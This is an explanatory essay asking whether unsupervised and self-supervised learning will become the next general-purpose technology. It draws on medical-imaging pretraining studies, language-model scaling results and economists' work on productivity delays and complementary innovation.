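# Unsupervised Machine Learning as the Next General-Purpose Technology: The Case For and Against

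## What unsupervised learning and general-purpose technology mean

Unsupervised learning is a branch of machine learning, the field in which computers work out rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An unsupervised program finds structure in data that nobody has marked with the right answers. Economists use the term "general-purpose technologies" for technologies such as steam power, electricity and the computer, which most of the economy comes to use, which keep improving, and which lead to further inventions in the fields that use them.

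From the mid-2010s, some machine-learning researchers, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, predicted that learning from unlabelled data would drive the next wave of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Separately, some economists began to class machine learning as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Together, these views suggest that unsupervised learning will be the next general-purpose technology, with large effects on the economy within a few decades. How far this is right depends on the evidence and on what "unsupervised learning" and "general-purpose technology" mean. Specialists in both fields use these terms in more than one way.

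### Learning with and without diagnoses

A hospital's archive of scans illustrates how the kinds of machine learning differ. A few hundred scans may come with a specialist's assessment in a form a computer can use, while many thousands have none, because specialists' time is expensive and hospitals keep producing new scans. Staff at Moorfields, the London eye hospital, took almost 1.5 million images in 2022 alone, according to the review *Foundation models in ophthalmology*.

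Supervised learning uses only the scans with a diagnosis. The model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a knee scan and outputs a probability that, for example, the meniscus (a pad of cartilage that cushions the joint) is torn. The training program compares that probability with the specialist's label, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next scan. Wang, Hazan and colleagues (2026), in *KneePreM*, trained a model this way on 703 labelled knee examinations and tested it on 235 others. It scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen knee with a defect above one without it, averaged over two defects, torn meniscus and damaged cartilage.

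Self-supervised learning makes use of the other scans. Wang and colleagues took 19,011 series of knee images with no diagnosis attached, blanked out 64% of each in small cubes, and trained a model to fill in the gaps from what remained. The training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and real brightness at each hidden point. This needed no labels, since the hidden part of the scan serves as the answer. After four days of training on a single graphics processor, the researchers kept the part of the model that encodes the image, added a new output layer for the two defects, and trained the whole model on the same 703 labelled examinations as before.

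The score rose from 0.714 to 0.777. With half the labelled examinations, the prepared model reached 0.722, slightly more than the unprepared model reached with all of them. The test set was small, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.777 runs from 0.727 to 0.822, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Results on a separate task, tracing the outlines of cartilage and menisci, suggest that preparation helps more when there are fewer labelled examinations. On a measure of overlap with the reference outlines, it raised the score from 0.835 to 0.842 with 86 labelled examinations and from 0.555 to 0.628 with four.

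Self-supervised learning uses the same arithmetic as supervised learning, correcting a model's guesses against right answers, but those answers come from the data instead of from a person. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats it as a type of unsupervised learning. The predictions about unsupervised learning are worth discussing in this broad sense, which covers today's large models.

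The older unsupervised methods are more limited. Clustering sorts the scans into groups of similar ones. A common procedure picks a number of groups, assigns each scan to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Zabihollahy and colleagues describe the same idea for slides of lymph-node tissue, where the hope is that the groups will match malignant and benign areas. This is not guaranteed, and knee scans could as easily fall into groups by make of scanner. Dimension reduction shortens the description of each scan. A scan in the form that Wang and colleagues used, 40 slices of 224 by 224 points, is a list of about two million numbers. Principal component analysis, which dates from 1901, finds the few combinations of those numbers along which the scans differ most and discards the rest. Both methods help a person see what is in a collection,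 but neither produces a model that can read scans.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model produces an answer, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce answers of the kind that scored well. Unlike a label, the score does not include the right answer. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), researchers first trained a model on worked examples of radiologists' reasoning. They then had it write its own interpretations of a larger set of chest X-rays, with a reward when the conclusion matched the abnormalities on record. This let them use the many hospital X-rays that come with a list of abnormalities, when very few come with a written account of the radiologist's reasoning. But the rewards still came from labels. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, group supervised and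 reinforcement learning together because in both, a person has to design the signal from which the machine learns.

### Pretraining

Wang and colleagues first trained their model at length on unlabelled scans, a stage called pretraining, and then briefly on labelled scans, a stage called fine-tuning. Developers of today's large models follow the same order, on a far larger scale and mostly with text.

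For text, the usual exercise is to predict the next word. Graves and Clancy describe such language models as splitting the data into a sequence of small pieces and predicting each piece from those before it. At every position in a document the model gives a probability to each word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) that might follow. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the word that did follow. A model that gave the actual next word a probability of one half incurs a penalty of 0.69; one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred incurs 4.6. Training lowers the sum of these penalties over the whole collection:

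−[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + log p(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …]

Once trained, the model can also write by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting the next. When Graves and Clancy wrote, the striking example was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could continue a story about unicorns plausibly for several paragraphs but mistakenly described them as having four horns.

After pretraining alone, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then, commonly, use reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this sequence. It starts with a general model that handles text and images, then specializes it for radiology reports in three stages. It fine-tunes the model to write reports,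 fine-tunes it again on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward factual accuracy and the correct location of anatomical regions.

Fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than pretraining it, and this is much of the economic appeal. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model called RETFound on 1.6 million unlabelled images of the retina. Pretraining took two weeks on eight high-end processors, while fine-tuning for a particular disease with 1,000 images took a little over an hour on one smaller processor. In predicting heart failure from the retina, RETFound outperformed three models pretrained in other ways while using only 10% of the labelled training data. Zhou and colleagues call RETFound a foundation model, the current term for a large model that its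 makers pretrain once on a vast body of unlabelled data and others then adapt to many uses.

In a later comparison, *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) trained about a dozen models on each of four retinal tasks. Pretraining raised accuracy on every task, by 5 to 18 percentage points. But RETFound, with 303 million parameters, justified its size only in grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy. On the other tasks, models a tenth of its size did as well or better after pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs that people had labelled. So pretraining can help even when it relies on labels, though it doesn't always. In the knee study, a model first trained on 9,262 annotated scans of the abdomen scored 0.686, worse than the model with no pretraining.

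The other comparison involves data that are hard to classify as labelled or unlabelled. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic to continue training two models with equal computing time. One learned from the images alone, and the other learned to match each image with its radiologist's report. The report-trained model improved more at recognising medical findings, while the image-only model was stronger on tasks involving the lines and tubes that doctors place in a patient's chest. Adding simple labels for the presence of tubes improved the report-trained model further, which surprised the researchers because it already had millions of reports. A report is a specialist's reading of the image, though it is not a label in the usual sense because nobody wrote it to train a machine. The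 text used to train language models is similar in that no one annotated it, but people wrote it and it contains a great deal of human judgement.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper, which identified three characteristics. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) restate these characteristics and try to measure them for electricity and information technology.

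- **Pervasive use.** The technology spreads to most sectors. Electric power reached every one of the fifteen manufacturing industries for which Jovanovic and Rousseau had data, and it spread fastest between 1899 and 1919.
- **Continuing improvement.** It gets better over time and so keeps lowering costs for its users. Here computing is the stronger case, since its price has fallen at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity did.
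- **Complementary innovation.** It makes new products and processes easier to invent, and users need these to profit from it. Early on, New England textile mills simply put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and let it turn the same shafts. Machines with motors of their own came later, and measured productivity began to rise only as they spread.

Jovanovic and Rousseau add a caution: most technologies have each of these marks to some degree. A general-purpose technology differs from an ordinary one by how much of them it has, so there will be borderline cases, and people can disagree about them in good faith. (Economists often shorten the term to its initials, which are also those in the name of GPT-2 and its successors, where they stand for "generative pre-trained transformer". The coincidence means nothing.)

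None of the three marks measures economic growth. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate that private businesses outside farming raised output by 2.6% in 2025 while using 1.7% more labour and capital combined, so their total factor productivity rose by 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Economists commonly read this growth as technology's contribution, although *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the bureau's handbook of methods, also attributes it to better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses.

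Economists disagree about whether large productivity gains belong in the definition. The economic historian Alexander Field objected that generality and importance often don't go together. The cotton gin arguably had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and made little difference. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that the pen fails their own list of six criteria because it has many close substitutes, but they concede Field's broader point. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had put more emphasis on productivity. Bekar and colleagues instead identify a general-purpose technology by its technical character alone and treat productivity gains as a possible consequence. On their definition, someone can accept that machine learning is general-purpose and still expect it to add little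 to measured growth, which would be a contradiction if the definition required large gains. Their definition is more useful here because it allows evidence about use to be weighed separately from evidence about growth.

### General-purpose and transformative

Writers on AI often say "transformative" where economists would say "general-purpose", but the two terms have different meanings. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to define "transformative" after finding that earlier definitions ranged from AI that goes beyond a narrow task to AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. They argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Doing away with electricity now, for example, would probably kill a great many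 people. Transformative changes differ in breadth, which is how many parts of life they touch, and in extremity, which is how big the change is for its time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these two dimensions to define three levels of transformative change.

| Level | What changes for good | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
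| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society; a widespread rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As above, and so extreme that measures of human progress and well-being shift | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

A model that permanently changed radiology but nothing else would be narrowly transformative at most. General-purpose technologies sit at the middle level, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress that even broad ones need not be extreme. Electricity changed nearly everything in daily life, but it did not alter long-run trends in income and well-being as the industrial revolution did. Calling unsupervised learning the next general-purpose technology therefore means comparing it with electricity. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made a bolder comparison in 2020 when he called AI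 "more profound than fire or electricity".

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by a technology's *potential* to bring about the change, because nobody can be certain of the outcome in advance. That is reasonable for planning, but it makes the framework weaker as a test, because slow or disappointing results never fully count as evidence against a classification.

### Three claims and who has to support them

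The expectation that unsupervised learning will be the next general-purpose technology combines three claims: that the technology is general, that its effects will be large, and that they will come within decades. People often argue for one claim and treat the others as proved.

Whether a technology is general-purpose depends largely on how it is used. An economist who classes machine learning as a whole as general-purpose has to show the three marks: that many sectors use it, that it keeps improving, and that its users are inventing things they could not have invented otherwise. Researchers who credit *unsupervised* learning must also show that pretraining on unlabelled data, rather than the labels, rewards, human-written text or computing power used with it, makes the systems useful in so many places. The medical studies support them up to a point, because learning from unlabelled scans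 helped most where labels were scarce. But the studies also found that labelled photographs did the same job for the retina with a much smaller model.

Whoever forecasts the size of the gains has the burden of proof, and showing that a model is capable is not enough. A model may read knee scans well but save a hospital very little money. The forecaster needs to estimate how many tasks the technology will reach and how much it will cut the cost of each, and eventually needs to show a rise in total factor productivity that other causes do not explain. Anyone who predicts change on the scale of the industrial revolution needs still more evidence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever produced that much change alone, though they note that AI may be better understood as a method that yields a cluster of technologies. A sceptic about size can fully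 accept that the technology is general-purpose and argue only that the savings are small.

Timing is the hardest of the three to pin down. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity grew more slowly in the eras of electricity and information technology than in the decades just before each arrived. Weak productivity growth in AI's early years would therefore fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic view. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could match electricity's effects in much less time, because it runs on information technology that is already in place, but they leave the question open. Those who expect the effects within decades have to explain why the complementary innovations will come quickly this time, and name a date after which flat productivity would count against them. Those who expect a longer wait have to say which innovations are missing and why firms will be slow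 to make them.

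## The machine-learning case: why learning without labels should be general

The machine-learning researchers who expected the most from unsupervised learning thought that a model trained on raw data would be useful for many tasks, whereas a model trained on labels is usually good for one. They argued that labels are scarce and tie a model to a single task, while unlabelled data is plentiful. To predict hidden parts of that data, a model has to learn whatever helps the prediction, and they argued that what it learns is useful for other tasks. They said almost nothing about productivity and seldom predicted when such models would arrive.

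### Why labels were not enough

A label carries little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for AI* that a label picking out one of N categories supplies, on average, at most log₂(N) bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The part of ImageNet used in the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition sorted about a million pictures into 1,000 categories. Each label therefore supplied at most 10 bits on average, and all the labels together came to little more than a megabyte, less than many single photographs take up.

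Labels also narrow what a model learns. Graves and Clancy pointed out that a network trained only to name the object in a picture is likely to ignore everything else in it. If the labels always refer to the foreground, the network may ignore the background, even when it would be useful for another purpose. Full captions would help, but they take people much longer to write than labels.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2, argued that adding more labelled tasks would not solve the problem either. It called the systems of the day "narrow experts". To become a generalist, a model would have to learn from many tasks, just as ordinary models learned from hundreds or thousands of examples. The two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 tasks.

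Raw text was far easier to get. Radford and his team collected about 8 million documents, 40 gigabytes in all, from 45 million web links without paying anyone to annotate them. People still influenced the selection, since the team kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points of approval there.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more sweeping argument, which LeCun (2017) quoted in a set of slides, *A Path to AI*. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. Setting that many connections by experience takes about 100,000 pieces of information a second, and only the senses, not parents or teachers, deliver that much. The argument assumes that experience, not inheritance, sets most of the connections. LeCun often cited infants' reactions to a toy car that seems to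 float in the air. According to his account in NYU Tandon's *"The Revolution Will Not be Supervised" Promises Facebook's Yann LeCun*, four-month-olds accept it, but infants a few months older are amazed. Researchers still dispute how much of this understanding babies learn and how much is built in.

There was good early evidence that what a network learns for one task can be reused for others, but some of it came from labelled data. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest developed detectors for edges and textures in its lower layers and for wheels and dogs in its higher ones. Graves and Clancy noted that other researchers could reuse these detectors for different visual tasks, such as recognising whole scenes. So reuse alone doesn't favour unsupervised learning. Its supporters needed the stronger claim that predicting everything in the data yields knowledge useful for more tasks than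 predicting a label does.

Some early support came from work on language. In a *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described networks that had learned to predict the next word in news stories. The networks represented each word as a list of numbers, and the lists for Tuesday and Wednesday were very similar, as were those for Sweden and Norway. The training data did not label any words as days or countries. The networks grouped them this way because similar words tend to have similar neighbours.

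### Next-word prediction, worked through

A language model's penalty for each word is in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The penalty is 1 bit for a word with a probability of one half and 6.6 bits for a word with a probability of one in a hundred.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and fragments of words. Before training, it gives each a probability of about 1 in 50,257, so its penalty is about 15.6 bits per prediction. When Radford and his team asked the trained model who came up with the theory of relativity, it gave the answer "Albert Einstein" a probability of 76.4%, for a penalty of only 0.39 bits. The penalty is larger when the model makes a mistake. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, GPT-2 gave California 59.2%. That left at most 40.8% for Alaska, so the penalty for the right answer would have been at least about 1.3 bits.

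The same parameters serve every sentence, so the changes that last through training are mostly those that help in many places.

A test called LAMBADA shows how the penalty falls as models grow. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, and the designers chose passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least about 50 words of context. Radford and his team tried four sizes of model, none trained for the test.

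| Parameters | Average penalty for the last word | Probability this corresponds to | Last words right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 5.1 bits | 2.8% | 46% |
| 345 million | 4.0 bits | 6.4% | 55% |
| 762 million | 3.4 bits | 9.2% | 60% |
| 1,542 million | 3.1 bits | 11.6% | 63% |

The scores in the last column are a little high because the researchers filtered out common words that could not end a sentence. Without the filter, the largest model got 53% right.

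*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, describes what a model learns as its predictions improve. Branwen measures prediction error in bits per character. A program that guesses characters blindly needs 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space appears about every five letters, lowers this to about 5. Learning spelling and vocabulary lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", lowers it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

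From there, the gains are tiny and increasingly hard to get. Take "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she" at even odds, which adds 1 bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely changes the average. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that closing the remaining gap requires common sense, logic and an understanding of other people's motives: "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

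The argument is appealing, but its figure for human prediction is shaky. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess upcoming letters and arrived at a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. GPT-2 scored 0.98 on one standard test, inside that range, but it did not write like a person. Its makers found it describing fires that burned under water. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it suggests that a good average score can hide serious gaps. Branwen had doubts too, and says that the thesis had always felt "too much like a magic trick". A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but a real model, with limited text and computing power, may not get anywhere near perfection.

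### Why prediction should include other tasks

Radford and his colleagues explained why a next-word predictor might learn to translate or answer questions without being trained to. Web text contains many incidental examples of these tasks. One page in their collection quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds better in French, as "parfum". To predict that last word well, a model needs to know some French. They argued that translation is next-word prediction on a small subset of text, so a model that predicted all text perfectly would also translate perfectly. They acknowledged that reaching that point is difficult. In their early experiments, large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

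Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, gave a more general argument in a 2023 talk, based on the link between prediction and compression. By Shannon's theory, if a model gives a message probability P, the message can be stored in about −log₂ P bits. Next-word training uses the same quantity as its penalty, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* with Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of ImageNet pictures to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the standard image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

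Sutskever wanted to explain why compressing one body of data should help with another. Let K(X) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data X, and K(X, Y) the length of the shortest that outputs both X and Y. If the two have nothing in common, K(X, Y) is about K(X) + K(Y). If they share structure, the program can store it once, and the saving is

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

Suppose X is a large collection of web text and Y is a small set of film reviews, each marked favourable or unfavourable. Both contain English vocabulary, grammar and people's ways of complaining. The ideal compressor need not relearn from Y what it learned about these from X, so it needs fewer marked reviews. According to notes on the talk *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*, the aim was to give unsupervised learning a mathematical foundation like the one supervised learning already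 had. In supervised learning, a model that does well on enough examples is guaranteed to do well on new ones of the same kind. Unsupervised learning had no such guarantee because its training objective differs from the task people eventually want done.

The argument has gaps, however. No program can always find the shortest program that produces given data, so a neural network can at best approximate the ideal compressor. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts a listener's objection at the talk that the order of the data affects a network in training but not the ideal compressor. In practice, the equivalence between prediction and compression also holds better in one direction than the other. Language models make good compressors, but language models built from compressors have predicted poorly, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone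 Compression* (2026). Its theoretical result is that good predictors correspond to good compressors of a particular "monotone" kind, not to good compressors in general.

The most important condition is that X and Y share structure that matters for the task. Sutskever's argument describes how much an ideal learner would gain if they do, but it can't establish whether they do. Web text and film reviews clearly overlap, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether unlabelled scans and a particular diagnosis do. In the retinal studies, labelled everyday photographs often worked as well as unlabelled scans.

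### The forecasts and the doubters

In their 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton acknowledged that supervised learning was more successful nearly everywhere, but wrote that "we expect unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term." They reasoned that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, "not by being told the name of every object". They didn't say when they expected this to happen or how to measure importance.

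LeCun made the claim famous in 2016 with a comparison quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019): "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He backed this with estimates of how much information each method supplies. A reward gives a few bits, and only for some examples, while a label gives 10 to 10,000 bits. Predicting any part of the input from any other part, such as the next frames of a video, gives millions. In his 2017 slides, he called these "unreliable bits".

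In February 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" but kept the proportions the same. He explained that the new word described the method better because the algorithms work much like supervised ones, by filling in blanks. Synced also quotes his forecast that "the next AI revolution will not be supervised or purely reinforced."

Graves and Clancy, writing for DeepMind, made a similar case that year. They reasoned that because data is rich and labels are sparse, most of what an algorithm learns must be an understanding of the data itself. They saw models that generate data as a stepping stone to general intelligence, but they too gave no date.

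LeCun's numbers look less persuasive when applied to GPT-2. It reads at most 1,024 words or fragments at a time, and each carries at most 15.6 bits. A full passage therefore supplies at most about 16,000 bits, which is not far above LeCun's upper figure for labels and far below millions. Video does supply millions of bits, but the method was struggling with video. LeCun's 2019 slides, *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, rate filling in blanks as "works great!" for text and "so-so" for images. He explained why in a 2020 lecture covered in The Next Web's *Self-supervised learning is the future of AI* (2020). A model can list a probability for every word in the dictionary, but nobody knew how to do that for every possible video frame, so a model that had to make a single prediction averaged the possible futures into a blur. The method seems to have succeeded on text because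 each passage held few bits, which were cleanly separated and mostly meaningful, and because there was so much text.

Reinforcement-learning researchers at DeepMind replied to the cake analogy by drawing a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, used the picture in a 2017 talk, where he argued that rewards need not be so sparse. Hindsight Experience Replay, for example, treats whatever the program achieved as if that had been the goal, so even a failed attempt produces a useful signal.

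Andrew Ng was more sceptical about the practical value of unsupervised learning, although he had worked on one of its best-known successes, a Google project in which a program learned the concept of a cat from unlabelled YouTube videos. Teaching a general audience at the end of the 2010s, he judged that supervised learning was the most economically valuable technique and that the value of unsupervised learning was "a lot smaller". He shared the hope behind the forecasts that machines could learn more as children do, noting that no parent has ever pointed out 10,000 coffee mugs to a child. But he thought this would take major breakthroughs that nobody yet knew how to make. Ng's judgement about the economy of the time was compatible with LeCun's about the future of research.

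### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was the first strong sign that prediction alone could produce a range of skills. Radford and his colleagues tested it on other tasks without further training, and the results were uneven.

- **Reading comprehension.** It scored 55 on a test where people score 89. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 questions and answers.
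- **Summarising.** When the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for a summary) after a news article, GPT-2 produced something like one. On the standard measures it barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.
- **Translation.** From French to English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that learned without paired translations. But the researchers had tried to remove all foreign-language pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.
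- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model.

Radford and his colleagues called this performance "far from use-able" in practice, but they were optimistic because scores on most tasks rose steadily with model size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) therefore predicted further gains from more data and computing power.

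Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned the trend into a formula. They found that the average penalty, or loss, falls as a power law with the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computing, and that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For the GPT-3 family, Branwen uses the curve

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

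where C is computing measured in days of work at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the loss is in natural logarithms. GPT-3 used about 3,640 such days, which gives a loss of 1.73, or 2.5 bits per word or fragment. The exponent is very small. Ten times the computing cuts the loss by only about 10%, and halving it would take nearly two million times as much. The curve was dependable but expensive to follow, and no one had a settled explanation for it. Why the loss follows a power law was still unclear in 2025, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

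GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes the OpenAI model, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI tested it with only an instruction, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The examples were part of the text the model read, and its parameters didn't change. Across 42 benchmarks, performance improved with model size under all three conditions, and fastest with several examples. So larger models were better at using examples to work out what someone wanted, although this was never a training goal. This matters to the claim of generality because a user could now give the same model a new task by describing it, without collecting labelled data or retraining.

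Branwen took GPT-3 as support for what the essay calls the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a design they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they need only train bigger versions on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. The weak version, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, is that computing power matters but researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one by one.

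The scaling results only partly support the strong version. They correctly predicted GPT-3's loss, but not which abilities would appear at a given loss. Branwen extended the curve to a further thousandfold increase in computing, which would lower the loss to about 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do.

### How the forecasts fared

The 2015 expectation came true for language within about six years. In 2021 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton reported that the leading language systems were "all pre-trained in a self-supervised manner" and that industry used them routinely. As recently as April 2020, a month before GPT-3, The Next Web had described the applications of unsupervised learning as very limited.

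The forecasts were less accurate in their details. The 2015 review predicted that progress in language would come from recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, once they learned to attend selectively to parts of a text. Selective attention did prove crucial, but in the transformer, which dropped the recurrent network. LeCun's 2017 slides called generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to fool another, "extremely promising" as a way to predict an uncertain future. In those slides and again in 2019, he wrote of video prediction that "we are far from a complete solution." In 2021 he, Bengio and Hinton still described the problem as essentially unsolved. LeCun had wanted machines to acquire common sense by watching the world, but the first big success came from training on text that people had written.

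Other parts of the forecasts were too vague to test. "The longer term" has no end date, and nobody said what would count as a revolution or how to measure the bulk of intelligence. Only Kaplan and his colleagues made a numerical prediction, and it was about a model's loss. None of the forecasts covered how many industries would use the technology or how much it would save them, so their success supports the claim that these systems are general but doesn't show that the effects will be large or come soon.

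Sutskever, one of the strongest advocates, has since become more cautious even about generality. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he discussed the problems with pretraining and said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

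## The economists' case: large gains after a long delay

While machine-learning researchers had forecast what their systems would be able to do, economists tried to predict the effect on output from the way earlier technologies had spread. The optimists among them mostly assume that AI is a general-purpose technology, so their arguments are mainly about the size and timing of its effects. They expect the gains to be large but to come late, because firms must first invent and pay for the things that make a new technology useful.

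### How inventions in different industries pay for one another

In 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg listed the features of a general-purpose technology and explained how one can keep growth going for a long time. They described a loop between the industry that makes the core technology and the industries that use it, in which an invention on either side makes invention on the other side more profitable.

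Suppose a software company could spend $10 million to build a program that drafts radiology reports (the figures are invented). With today's language model, so many drafts need correcting that hospitals would pay only $8 million in total, and the company doesn't build it. Then the developer improves the model, hospitals become willing to pay $14 million, and the company goes ahead. The hospitals use the model heavily through the program, so the developer can expect to earn more from the next improvement than it did from the last. It makes that improvement, which makes a program for checking contracts worth building too. The hospitals' spending has therefore helped law firms that have no dealings with them.

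The same loop can be slow to start. The software company cannot charge the law firms for the better model that its product helped to finance, so it has less reason to invest than if it received the full benefit. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that weak incentives in one industry reduce invention in all the others. The developer hesitates to improve a model that has few customers, while possible customers wait for a better model before redesigning their work around it.

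Trajtenberg and Elhanan Helpman built a model of growth on this idea in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. Each new general-purpose technology prompts firms to invest in complementary inputs, and it affects the economy only when enough of these exist. Growth therefore comes in cycles. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall in the first phase, and growth picks up only in the second. In some later models, a general-purpose technology can renew growth smoothly, without this slump. So the loop by itself doesn't imply an early slump. Whether one occurs depends on how much firms must invest before they get anything back, which they can find out only by trying.

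### Four explanations for weak productivity

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, applied this reasoning to AI. Machines' error rate in labelling ImageNet photographs had fallen from over 30% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2017, compared with about 5% for people. Yet US output per hour of work had grown by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8% of the previous decade, and productivity growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries in the data. The economist Robert Solow had remarked on a similar conflict in 1987, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors considered four explanations for the apparent conflict between AI's progress and slow productivity growth.

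One possibility is that the hopes for AI are false. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they think it is too early to give up on AI because even a few existing technologies could noticeably raise productivity.

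If mismeasurement explains the slowdown, the gains have already arrived but don't show up in the statistics. Smartphones and social networks take up much of people's time but cost little, so they add little to measured output. But several studies using different methods found that mismeasurement could not account for most of the slowdown. Statisticians also missed many of the benefits of earlier inventions, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the share they miss has grown.

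Alternatively, a few firms might be capturing the gains while others waste resources trying to take those gains from them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting online advertisements and trading securities automatically, and in both, one firm's gain is often another's loss. Productivity gaps between leading and average firms had also widened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that gains can be unequal without being wasted, and that nobody had shown enough waste to cancel the benefits.

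Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, delay, because only it allows the optimists to be right about the technology and the statisticians to be right about the past decade. Firms need time to accumulate enough of the new equipment to affect the whole economy. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Firms also have to discover which complementary innovations they need, and existing firms are often bad at this because they are so good at the old way of working. Online shopping accounted for 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, when its promise was already common knowledge, and took nearly two more decades to have a major effect on traditional retailers.

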